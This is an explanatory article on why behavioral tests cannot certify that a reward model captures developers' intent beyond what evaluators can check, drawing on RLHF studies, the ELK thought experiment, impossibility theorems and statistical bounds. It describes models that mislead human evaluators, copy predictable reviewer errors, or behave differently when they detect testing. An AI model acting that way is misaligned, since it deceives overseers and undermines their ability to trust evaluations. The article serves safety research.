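# The argument that behavioral tests cannot certify a reward model beyond what its evaluators can judge

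## Reward models and the outputs their evaluators cannot judge

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system in place of a human judge. Given a request and a candidate response, such as a bug report and a proposed code change, it returns a number that should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reward models because training takes far more judgments than people can supply by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) lists two further uses: selecting data for fine-tuning, and ranking several finished responses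 so that only the best reaches the user.

Developers usually check whether a reward model's scores follow what they wanted by comparing the scores with judgments they already trust. An argument in AI safety holds that these comparisons have a limit, because the results of any finite set of tests on outputs people can check fit several scoring rules, and those rules may disagree on outputs nobody can check.

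### Training on comparisons

To train a reward model, developers typically collect two responses to the same prompt, and a judge marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or another language model. Zhong and colleagues say developers have turned to AI judges because human labels are expensive and people struggle to evaluate complex behavior from systems that outperform them.

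A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. The training penalty for each labeled pair is log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). This is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points and about 3.05 when it trails by 3 points, so training pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

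*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. If every rejected response in the training pairs is obviously bad, the network may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. The formula includes a label for which response a judge preferred, but no term for which response is actually better.

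### How developers validate a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it did not see in training. Pairwise accuracy, as *RMGAP* (2026) defines it, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, so random guessing would get 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is stricter because the preferred response must outscore every alternative. Pairwise accuracy remains the default in specialist fields. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, uses it as the primary metric. When language models act as judges, the benchmark runs them twice on each pair, with the order swapped, because the position of a response can affect their judgments.

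The first widely used public benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), paired each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, across chat, reasoning and safety. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most of the benchmark gives the reward model one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model tested averaged 84.1% over six domains, scoring 96.7% on safety, 77.6% on mathematics and only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks, including JudgeBench, whose 620 response pairs emphasize factual and logical correctness.

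Researchers disagree about how well such scores predict a reward model's usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench had come to correlate with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report a strong positive correlation for their newer benchmark, but warn that a reward model can do badly in RLHF if it comes from a different model family than the language model it trains.

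In deciding how far to trust a reward model, where the right answers come from matters more than this dispute. *RewardBench 2* uses small programs to check whether a response followed a precise instruction. For factual questions, two language models must agree on whether a response is accurate, and the researchers spot-check the results. For mathematics, a majority vote proposes the correct answer and a person verifies every item. These procedures are sensible, but each one restricts the benchmark to questions that a person or a program could settle.

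### The evaluator's horizon

The evaluator's horizon is the limit beyond which evaluators, with their time, tools and expertise, cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad. An output is checkable if it falls within this horizon and uncheckable otherwise. The horizon depends on who the evaluators are and the conditions they work in, so a reviewer with a day and a debugger can judge more outputs than the same reviewer with ten minutes. Some questions lie outside it because experts have no agreed way to answer them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, and predicts that human experts will disagree about such judgments.

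*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that evaluators can reach the limit of what they can judge even with small models that are now long out of date. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which was checked with an average of 34 automatic tests. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the outputs on 250 questions from each dataset. Readers had three minutes per answer. Students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

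They judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF:

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the readers did little better than chance even before RLHF. After RLHF, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points in all three settings, while the share that were correct barely changed. Approval of programs rose partly because wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first.

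Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and published a serious critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, and that the pipeline cut the language model's passages so short that 86 to 88% of questions became unanswerable. Under those conditions, training could reward little except a persuasive tone. They reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, though they also found truncation in the programming task. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

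The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges. Its error rates from before RLHF are more reliable, since they depend on how the evaluators judged the outputs they saw. Attentive people who were paid to be right got about four in ten short verdicts wrong on a reading task, and about three in ten on programs.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition fails. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion described its function correctly. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They reported about the same confidence in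 both cases, roughly 4 out of 5. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones lowered accuracy while raising confidence.

An example from the paper shows how small the fault can be. A function should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion compares only pairs with different values, when it should compare pairs in different positions. If the list contains the same number twice, the function correctly returns True, but the assertion can wrongly reject it. A programmer could find this fault in half an hour, but the participants had 45 to 60 minutes for ten such items.

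People notice defects much more easily when the symptoms are visible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code on its own. The agent delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

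Even subject experts can miss many of an AI judge's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. This task is close to auditing a reward model, since both involve reviewing a judge.

Research mathematics offers a case with stronger reviewers and much harder material. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts later confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. The paper also describes an AI-assisted proof that had passed three AI reviews after a round of repairs before OSVerify found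 an error that broke it. These are the paper's own claims, made while comparing OSVerify favorably with other AI checkers, so an independent count would be useful. If they hold up, they also show that a better tool can extend what evaluators can judge.

In all of these studies, somebody could eventually determine the right answer because they had more time, a formal definition, a better tool or a record of the planted errors. Without the right answer, nobody could have counted the mistakes. The error rates therefore describe outputs just beyond what one group could judge but within what another could. No comparable figure exists for outputs that nobody can judge.

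### Two scoring rules and a pair of patches

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a software company uses a reward model to pick the better of two code patches, which are proposed changes to a program. Its reviewers can check 70% of the comparisons that the reward model will meet. In a typical one, both patches repair a function that reads dates, and a reviewer can run the tests and read twenty lines. The reviewers cannot check the other 30%. For example, two patches might reorganize how parts of a large system share memory and differ only in a failure that appears under rare timing. The company has reviewers carefully judge 1,000 of the checkable comparisons and finds that the reward model picked the worse patch in 20.

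Two rules could explain the reward model's picks. Under the intended rule, a patch scores well if it does what the developers want, which here means fixing the fault without introducing a new one. Under the approval rule, a patch scores well if the reviewers would conclude that it does. The two rules lead to the same pick for the date function, because the reviewers' conclusion is reliable there. They can lead to different picks for the memory patches, because the reviewers might approve a patch that is tidy and confidently described but still contains the rare failure.

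Wen and colleagues made nearly the same distinction. They separated an oracle reward, which is what developers truly want, from a human reward, which is what people conclude under time pressure, and treated the reward used in training as an easily obtained stand-in for the human one. For the programming task they built that stand-in by hand. Reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This crude rule predicted the reviewers' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49.

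A reward model has intent capture if it follows the intended rule, even on outputs that evaluators cannot check. A model without it can still reproduce its training labels, because the labels record the reviewers' conclusions and not the rule behind them. The company in the example wants intent capture, but its audit has measured only agreement with reviewers on comparisons they judge reliably.

The company's audit of 1,000 comparisons provides only behavioral evidence, which comes from a model's inputs and outputs. Benchmark accuracy is also behavioral evidence, however many items the benchmark contains. Internal evidence comes from the network's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a score) or the causal structure that connects them. Researchers can gather it with a probe, a small classifier they train on activations to detect a property, such as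 whether a patch contains a bug. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once, so that researchers can examine them separately.

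## Why agreement on checkable outputs leaves the rest undecided

Either the intended rule or the approval rule could have produced the company's audit result, 980 correct picks in 1,000 comparisons. The argument that such an audit cannot establish intent capture has five premises:

1. The developers test the reward model only on checkable outputs.
2. On checkable outputs, the intended rule and the approval rule lead to the same picks.
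3. On some uncheckable outputs, they lead to different picks.
4. For all the developers know, training could have produced a reward model that follows either rule.
5. The developers have no internal evidence that separates the two rules.

Therefore, the test results do not show that the reward model has intent capture.

Researchers who resist the conclusion usually reject one of the premises. Some challenge premise 1 by training a reward model on easy problems and testing it on hard ones whose answers they already know. Others give evaluators more time, better tools or AI assistants, so that fewer outputs fall under premise 3. Some challenge premise 4 by arguing that inductive bias favors the intended rule, and others challenge premise 5 by using probes and other internal evidence. Rejecting premise 2 does not help, because mistaken labels give the approval rule an advantage. Statistical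 bounds are consistent with all five premises and measure how well a passed test supports conclusions about further outputs of the same kind.

The step from premises to conclusion is a short piece of probability. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × P(results | intended rule) / P(results | approval rule).

If the two rules predict the same results, and a network following either one would make mistakes equally often, the fraction equals 1. Someone who gave the intended rule odds of 4 to 1 before the audit should still give it 4 to 1 afterward, and the same would hold after 100,000 comparisons. The audit is still useful because a reward model that simply favored the longer patch would have failed it.

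The rules give different results for the memory patches in the company's example. Suppose patch A is short and well commented but releases a block of memory too early. The program almost always finishes reading the block in time, but once in several million requests, another user's data has already filled it, and the program sends that data to the wrong person. An attacker who discovers the timing can trigger the leak deliberately. Patch B is longer and harder to follow, but it holds the block until nothing needs it. With the time they have, the reviewers would choose patch A.

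| Comparison | Intended rule picks | Approval rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| Date function: A mishandles leap years, and a simple test exposes it | B | B |
| Search function: B lists one result twice, and the output shows it | A | A |
| Memory: A leaks data under rare timing | B | A |

Every comparison in the audit resembles the first two rows. If reviewers would choose the worse patch in one of every five uncheckable comparisons, the rules differ on 6% of all the comparisons the reward model scores (20% of the 30% that are uncheckable), and no audit of date functions would reveal the difference. That share could grow if the company trains a coding model on these scores and the reward model follows the approval rule, because training would then encourage patches like A.

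### The vault, the diamond and the tampered camera

The contrast between the two rules goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow what the actuators do. One network, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model, effectively a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video scores best.

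Some action sequences end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or with a camera showing the diamond in place when the room is empty. The predicted video looks perfect, so the search may select those actions. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast the misleading video unless its internal computation accounted for the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information it has about things its developers cannot observe, such as the tampering.

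An obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra output on the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can answer these questions reliably when a weak AI operates the vault and everything that happens is plain to see, but not when a theft is sophisticated. The owner trains the reporter on the scenes people can judge and hopes that it will answer truthfully about the rest.

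Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and answers "inside the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator says the diamond is still there in both worlds, while the direct translator says so only in the first.

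The direct translator corresponds to the intended rule and the human simulator to the approval rule. The comparison is limited because a reporter can translate only what the predictor contains. If a reward model does not represent the early release of memory, it cannot take it into account, whichever rule it follows. Christiano and colleagues therefore count an answer as the kind of failure they study only if the model gives it despite having the relevant knowledge. For a company deciding whether to ship patch A, a reward model that cannot detect the leak is as dangerous as one that detects it but scores by approval anyway. The remedies differ, though, because a larger network might fix the lack of ability but leave the approval rule in place.

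Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But the honest reporter and the human simulator have exactly the same training error, and it is not obvious which one the training algorithm would find. Because they want methods that work in the worst case, they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. A developer who accepts some risk could reasonably set a lower bar, but would need an estimate of how likely the failure is, which the thought experiment does not provide.

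### Mistaken labels favor the approval rule

The human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data equally well only if the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator can copy those mistakes but the translator cannot, so training favors the simulator.

Mistakes in 1% of the labels can make the total training penalty about 60% higher for the intended rule than for the approval rule. A reward model's penalty on a pair is about 0.05 when a 3-point lead matches the label and 3.05 when it contradicts the label. Suppose that reviewers label 10,000 pairs of patches and choose the worse patch in 100 of them for a predictable reason, such as a confident description. A network that follows the approval rule and always separates the patches by 3 points has a total penalty of about 490. A network that follows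 the intended rule with the same margins has a total of about 790.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If the 100 reviewers' errors were random, a network that predicted the reviewers' usual conclusions would get those pairs wrong too. Real errors are probably a mixture of random and predictable ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, a crude two-test rule predicted reviewers' verdicts, which suggests that some errors are predictable.

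Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, a label error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. Getting a billion examples without a single error would require a rate of about one in a billion. Human reviewers working quickly make mistakes far more often than either rate allows. Christiano and colleagues propose ways to reduce the damage, such as penalizing an answer only when a person confidently judges it worse than an alternative, using an AI critic to point out how a verdict might be wrong, and rechecking or discarding the few labels that most influence the result. They also expect that if training favored the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would still produce that reporter when the number of mistakes was small enough. They therefore regard the tie under perfect labels as the harder problem and concentrate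 on it.

### The impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the thought experiment into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which represent a situation as points joined by arrows. Each point is a fact, a decision or a reward. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker can observe that fact.

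One of their examples is close to the company's problem. A model has to predict whether a piece of code is correct. Y stands for whether it really is, D for the model's answer, E for the evaluator's verdict and U for the training reward. When the code is simple, the evaluator observes Y directly. When it contains a subtle failure, Y is latent, meaning hidden from the evaluator, who has to infer it from other signs. In both cases the reward is

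U = 1 if D is the value of Y that is most probable given what the evaluator observes, and U = 0 otherwise.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator correctly understands how the world works and lacks only some of the facts. They call this assumption overly optimistic.

The argument relies mainly on three definitions. A model is robustly capable on a set of situations if it obtains the highest possible expected reward in each of them. It is honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. It is an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. Honest answers can be false, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when a sufficiently capable model observes enough to settle the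 question, its answer is honest exactly when it is true. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they always knew which answers were true.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the model's best prediction of the verdict differs from the best prediction of the truth. For example, reviewers might approve 90% of the patches of a recognizable type, tidy and confidently described, even though 80% of them are faulty. The model earns 0.9 on average if it answers "correct" for these patches, because it matches the reviewers 90% of the time, and only 0.1 if it answers "faulty", which is its best guess about the truth. According to the theorem, when evaluators make such mistakes, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator.

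The theorem assumes, following earlier work by Richens and Everitt, that the model's answer affects the world only through the reward and that the best way of answering depends on the circumstances. Two other limits matter more in practice. First, the proof shows that the model must copy the evaluator in the training situations where the mistake occurs, but it doesn't cover other situations. A model could reproduce the reviewers' blind spot for tidy patches and still give its own best guess about everything else. Second, the theorem describes models that obtain the highest possible reward, and real training stops short of that. It therefore does not contradict the expectation of Christiano and colleagues that a strong enough lean toward honesty would survive a few bad labels.

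Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training altogether. Its proof has four steps:

1. The evaluator is always right during training, so "reward true answers" and "reward answers that match the evaluator" have the same best strategies in every training situation.
2. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the best strategy for one reward does badly on the other.
3. Consider a model that matches the evaluator as well as possible everywhere. Its performance in training is perfect.
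4. A training strategy that is indifferent between models with perfect training performance may therefore produce this one.

The theorem implies only that training may produce the simulator. It assigns no probability to that outcome, and would be equally true if the simulator emerged from one training run in a million or from almost all of them.

| Assumption behind Theorem 5.2 | What changes without it |
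|---|---|
| The evaluator makes no mistakes during training | If the mistakes are learnable, Theorem 5.1 applies and the simulator earns the highest reward |
| The evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training | The two rules agree everywhere, and it no longer matters which one the model follows |
| The model earns the highest possible reward in every training situation | A weaker model may follow neither rule |
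| The training strategy is indifferent between models that do so | Developers may have good reason to expect one rule rather than the other |
| The developers and the model divide the world into the same variables | A question may have no counterpart in the model, and an honest answer becomes hard to define |

The assumption of indifference is the most important of these. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. This is nearly the same as premise 4, so the theorem cannot be used as evidence for premise 4. It does show that if developers cannot predict which rule training will produce, perfect labels do not remove the difficulty. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy relying only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. It omits the indifference assumption, which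 the theorem and the paper's conclusion both include. Real training algorithms are more likely to produce some networks than others that fit the data equally well. If they reliably favored honest networks, and developers had good evidence of this, the theorem would not apply.

Friedl and colleagues write about agents that answer questions, but note that their results also cover systems that are not agents. A reward model fits the setting if we treat which of two patches is better as the question and the difference between their scores as the answer.

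### Reward models that behave differently under test

Test results can also fail to hold outside the test because a model responds to the test itself. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a hypothesis is identifiable if every rival predicts a different pattern of data, so enough data would single it out.

The main theorem makes three assumptions. First, evaluators observe the model in a finite set of interactions. Second, the model's behavior can depend on a cue that correlates with testing, such as a phrase in its instructions or the format of a request. Third, two hypotheses about the model match on every tested interaction and differ on some others. Both hypotheses then assign the same probability to any given test record, so no analysis of the records can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro rightly presents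 this as a conditional result and not as a universal impossibility, because the third assumption is already close to the conclusion. The proof would work without the cue, but the cue explains how a model could behave well in every test and badly afterward.

Santos-Grueiro's paper illustrates the mechanism with a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge during testing, but are present only half the time in later use. Santos-Grueiro compared an agent that always avoids the lava with one that takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in test conditions, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 0.008%. In the later conditions, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 48.381%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language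 model to behave differently when its instructions announced an evaluation. This shows that a network can behave this way, but not that ordinary training causes it to.

Behavior that depends on a test cue, which Santos-Grueiro calls evaluation awareness, leaves the same gap in the evidence as the approval rule, but for a different reason. A reward model that does this might pick the right date patch during the company's audit and the wrong one in daily use, even though the reviewers could judge both. The gap comes from how the company collected its evidence, so it could help to audit a random sample of the comparisons that the reward model handles in daily use, with nothing to mark them as a test.

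Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound on how far such a model's behavior can change:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any outcome, and I measures how much the model's information reveals about whether it is being tested or used. If that information reveals nothing, I is 0 and the model must behave identically in testing and use. If I is 0.005, the probability of any given pick can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

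Sampling comparisons at random and hiding every sign of an audit would not help the company catch a reward model that follows the approval rule. The model would pick patch A in tests and in daily use alike, without relying on any cue, and the company's reviewers would still approve that patch.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Any finite set of observations fits more than one rule, a problem philosophers discussed long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

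Saul Kripke gives an arithmetic version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). An operation called "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both operations and don't determine whether 68 and 57 should give 125 or 5.

A critic could object that the argument about reward models is the same puzzle. People trust emeralds to stay green, and they trust a pocket calculator to add numbers its makers never tried. The critic could say the argument must contain a mistake, because if agreement on tested cases were no evidence about untested ones, every scientific law and engineering test would be worthless.

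This objection defeats any version of the argument that relies only on a rival rule being possible. Santos-Grueiro's third assumption is only that such a rule is possible, which is a good reason to treat the theorem as describing a risk rather than measuring it. Christiano and colleagues avoid the objection by explicitly setting aside rules such as "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'", because they expect realistic training to eliminate them.

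The approval rule is harder to dismiss than Goodman's, because it describes the process that produced the data. No known process would make emeralds change color on Goodman's date, but reviewers did look at patches and record their conclusions, and those records supplied every label the reward model learned from.

Predictable reviewing errors in a reward model's training data strengthen the case for the approval rule, because they fit that rule and not the intended one. If the labels were perfect, the two rules would fit them equally well, just as the emeralds examined so far fit "green" and "grue" equally well. Realistic labels contain these errors, so the approval rule fits them better.

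The two cases also differ in whether further observation exposes the error. After Goodman's date, anyone can look at a newly mined emerald and see that it is green. Someone using quus would be found out when they answered 5. But if the reward model wrongly prefers patch A and the company asks its reviewers to check the choice, they confirm it. More observation of the same kind makes the company more confident without correcting the error.

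Goodman's own solution was to extend descriptions with a good record of past use, and "green" has a much longer record than "grue". A reward model has no comparable record on uncheckable outputs, because nobody could count its successes there. Experiments on problems that are hard for one group of evaluators but checkable by another could begin to build such a record, though only for outputs that somebody can eventually judge.

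Kripke's skepticism is stronger than the argument about reward models requires. He asked whether any fact, even one about a person's mind, determines which operation that person meant. The company's question has a definite answer even if Kripke's does not, because the finished network will score either patch A or patch B higher, and one of them is better. But the company cannot learn which is better from its reviewers' verdicts. The argument therefore allows that evidence from inside the network might help, whereas a thorough skeptic about rules would doubt that evidence too.

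Later observation can sometimes expose the error. The leak in patch A might eventually appear in the company's logs, or a customer might complain about receiving a stranger's data. If the company traces such failures back to the comparisons that caused them, it gains evidence that its reviewers could not have supplied. In the vault, the owner could install more cameras or send someone to inspect the diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider such precautions sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every sensor or interfere with the person making the inspection. For an ordinary company today, delay may be the bigger problem, since a flaw that takes two years to surface can affect every patch the reward model selects in the meantime. Some errors may never surface. For example, if a reward model misjudges how relevant an experiment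 is to whether an AI agent is scheming, there may never be a log entry or complaint that reveals the mistake.

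## Calculating what a passed test set supports

The company's audit supports a firm claim about checkable comparisons and a much weaker one about everything the reward model scores.

### Comparisons like the tested ones

Suppose the 1,000 audited comparisons are a random sample of the checkable comparisons that the reward model meets in daily use. If its true error rate on these is p, the probability that an audit finds at most 20 errors is

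P(at most 20 errors) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), summed over k = 0 to 20,

where C(1000, k) counts the ways to choose which k comparisons go wrong. This probability is about 56% if p is 2%, 18% if p is 2.5%, and 3% if p is 3%. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5%, which here is about 2.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one audit in twenty would look this good.

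The bound is simpler when an audit finds no errors. If the error rate is p, the probability of n correct picks in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean audit of 1,000 comparisons therefore supports an error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 comparisons with no errors.

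The 2.9% figure is too optimistic if the company used the same 1,000 comparisons to choose the best of 20 candidate reward models, because the winner's score was probably due partly to luck. Allowing for all 20 candidates raises the bound to about 3.6%. If the reviewers' careful judgments are wrong 1% of the time, the reward model's true error rate could also be one percentage point higher than its rate of disagreement with them.

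### The range for all comparisons

To keep the arithmetic simple, take the error rate on checkable comparisons to be exactly the 2% that the audit found. If u is the unknown error rate on uncheckable comparisons, then

overall error rate = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × u.

The first part is 1.4%. Since u can be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate lies between 1.4% and 31.4%. Using the 2.9% upper bound instead of 2% raises the top of the range to 32.0%.

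However many more date functions the company audited, the range would still be 30 points wide. If only 5% of comparisons were uncheckable, it would run from 1.9% to 6.9%. Otherwise the company has to assume something about u:

| Assumption about uncheckable comparisons | Value of u | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 1.4% to 31.4% |
| The reward model does at least as well as a coin flip | 0 to 50% | 1.4% to 16.4% |
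| It follows the approval rule, and reviewers would choose the worse patch one time in five | 20% | 7.4% |
| It does as well as on checkable comparisons | 2% | 2.0% |

The coin-flip assumption can be too optimistic. If hidden faults tend to come in tidy, well-described patches, a reward model that follows the approval rule will do worse than chance on the comparisons where the faults occur.

A few labels that take specialists a week each can achieve more than any number of quick ones. Suppose the company draws 60 uncheckable comparisons at random and gives a team of specialists a week on each. If the team settles all 60 and the reward model picked correctly every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on u. Combined with the 2.9% bound, this puts the overall error rate below about 3.5%. This works only if the team can settle every comparison drawn. If it settles 45 and the company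 drops the other 15, the result covers only the kind of comparison that specialists can settle in a week.

### Predicting an agent from its behavior

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to AI systems that choose actions. It assumes that an agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and takes the action with the best expected result according to that model. It also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every action in its training environment. An observer who has seen all of the agent's behavior there wants to predict what it will do in a new environment.

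In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and each patient's outcome is good (1) or bad (0). A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had. The observer knows that all of those patients had good outcomes with treatment 1 and half did with treatment 0. The other 60% never had that blood pressure, so a world model that fits the training data perfectly could predict any outcomes for them at that level.

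The expected outcome under the second drug could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match on every training observation. Treatment 1 has the higher expected outcome in one (0.8 against 0.2), and treatment 0 does in the other (0.8 against 0.4).

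They then vary what the observer knows:

| What the observer knows | Advantage of treatment 1 that the bounds allow |
|---|---|
| Only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 | −1 to 1 |
| All training behavior, and that the second drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same as the second row, but the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
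| All training behavior, and that blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 to 1 |
| The same as the fifth row, and that 90% of the new patients will have the level in question | −0.55 to 1 |

The proxy case is closest to the company's problem, since reviewers' approval is a proxy for what the developers want. The range stays informative only because the observer knows how closely the proxy follows the real outcome. Without that knowledge, the range widens to −1 to 1. It also widens to −1 to 1 when the environment changes in an unspecified way, and Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of training behavior can then rule out any action.

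Their results also include an exact condition under which behavior does rule out an action, and the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in training. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range further. The theorems apply to the company only by analogy, because they concern agents that choose actions for their expected results, and a reward model only assigns scores. The arithmetic is still the same, because the width of the range comes from the unobserved cases in both settings.

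### What unlabeled comparisons add

The company does have the uncheckable comparisons themselves, only without the right answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed how such unlabeled examples can contribute to a bound. They call the domain with plentiful right answers the source and the domain where the model will be used the target. For the company, these are the checkable and the uncheckable comparisons. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, their bound is

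target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

Here d is the divergence between the two domains. Any two rules that training might produce disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and d/2 is the largest gap between those rates for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule achieves.

The proof takes three steps, in which the "best joint rule" is the one that achieves λ:

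1. In the target, the reward model is wrong at most as often as the best joint rule is wrong plus as often as the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target at most d/2 more often than they disagree in the source.
3. In the source, they disagree at most as often as the reward model is wrong plus as often as the best joint rule is wrong.

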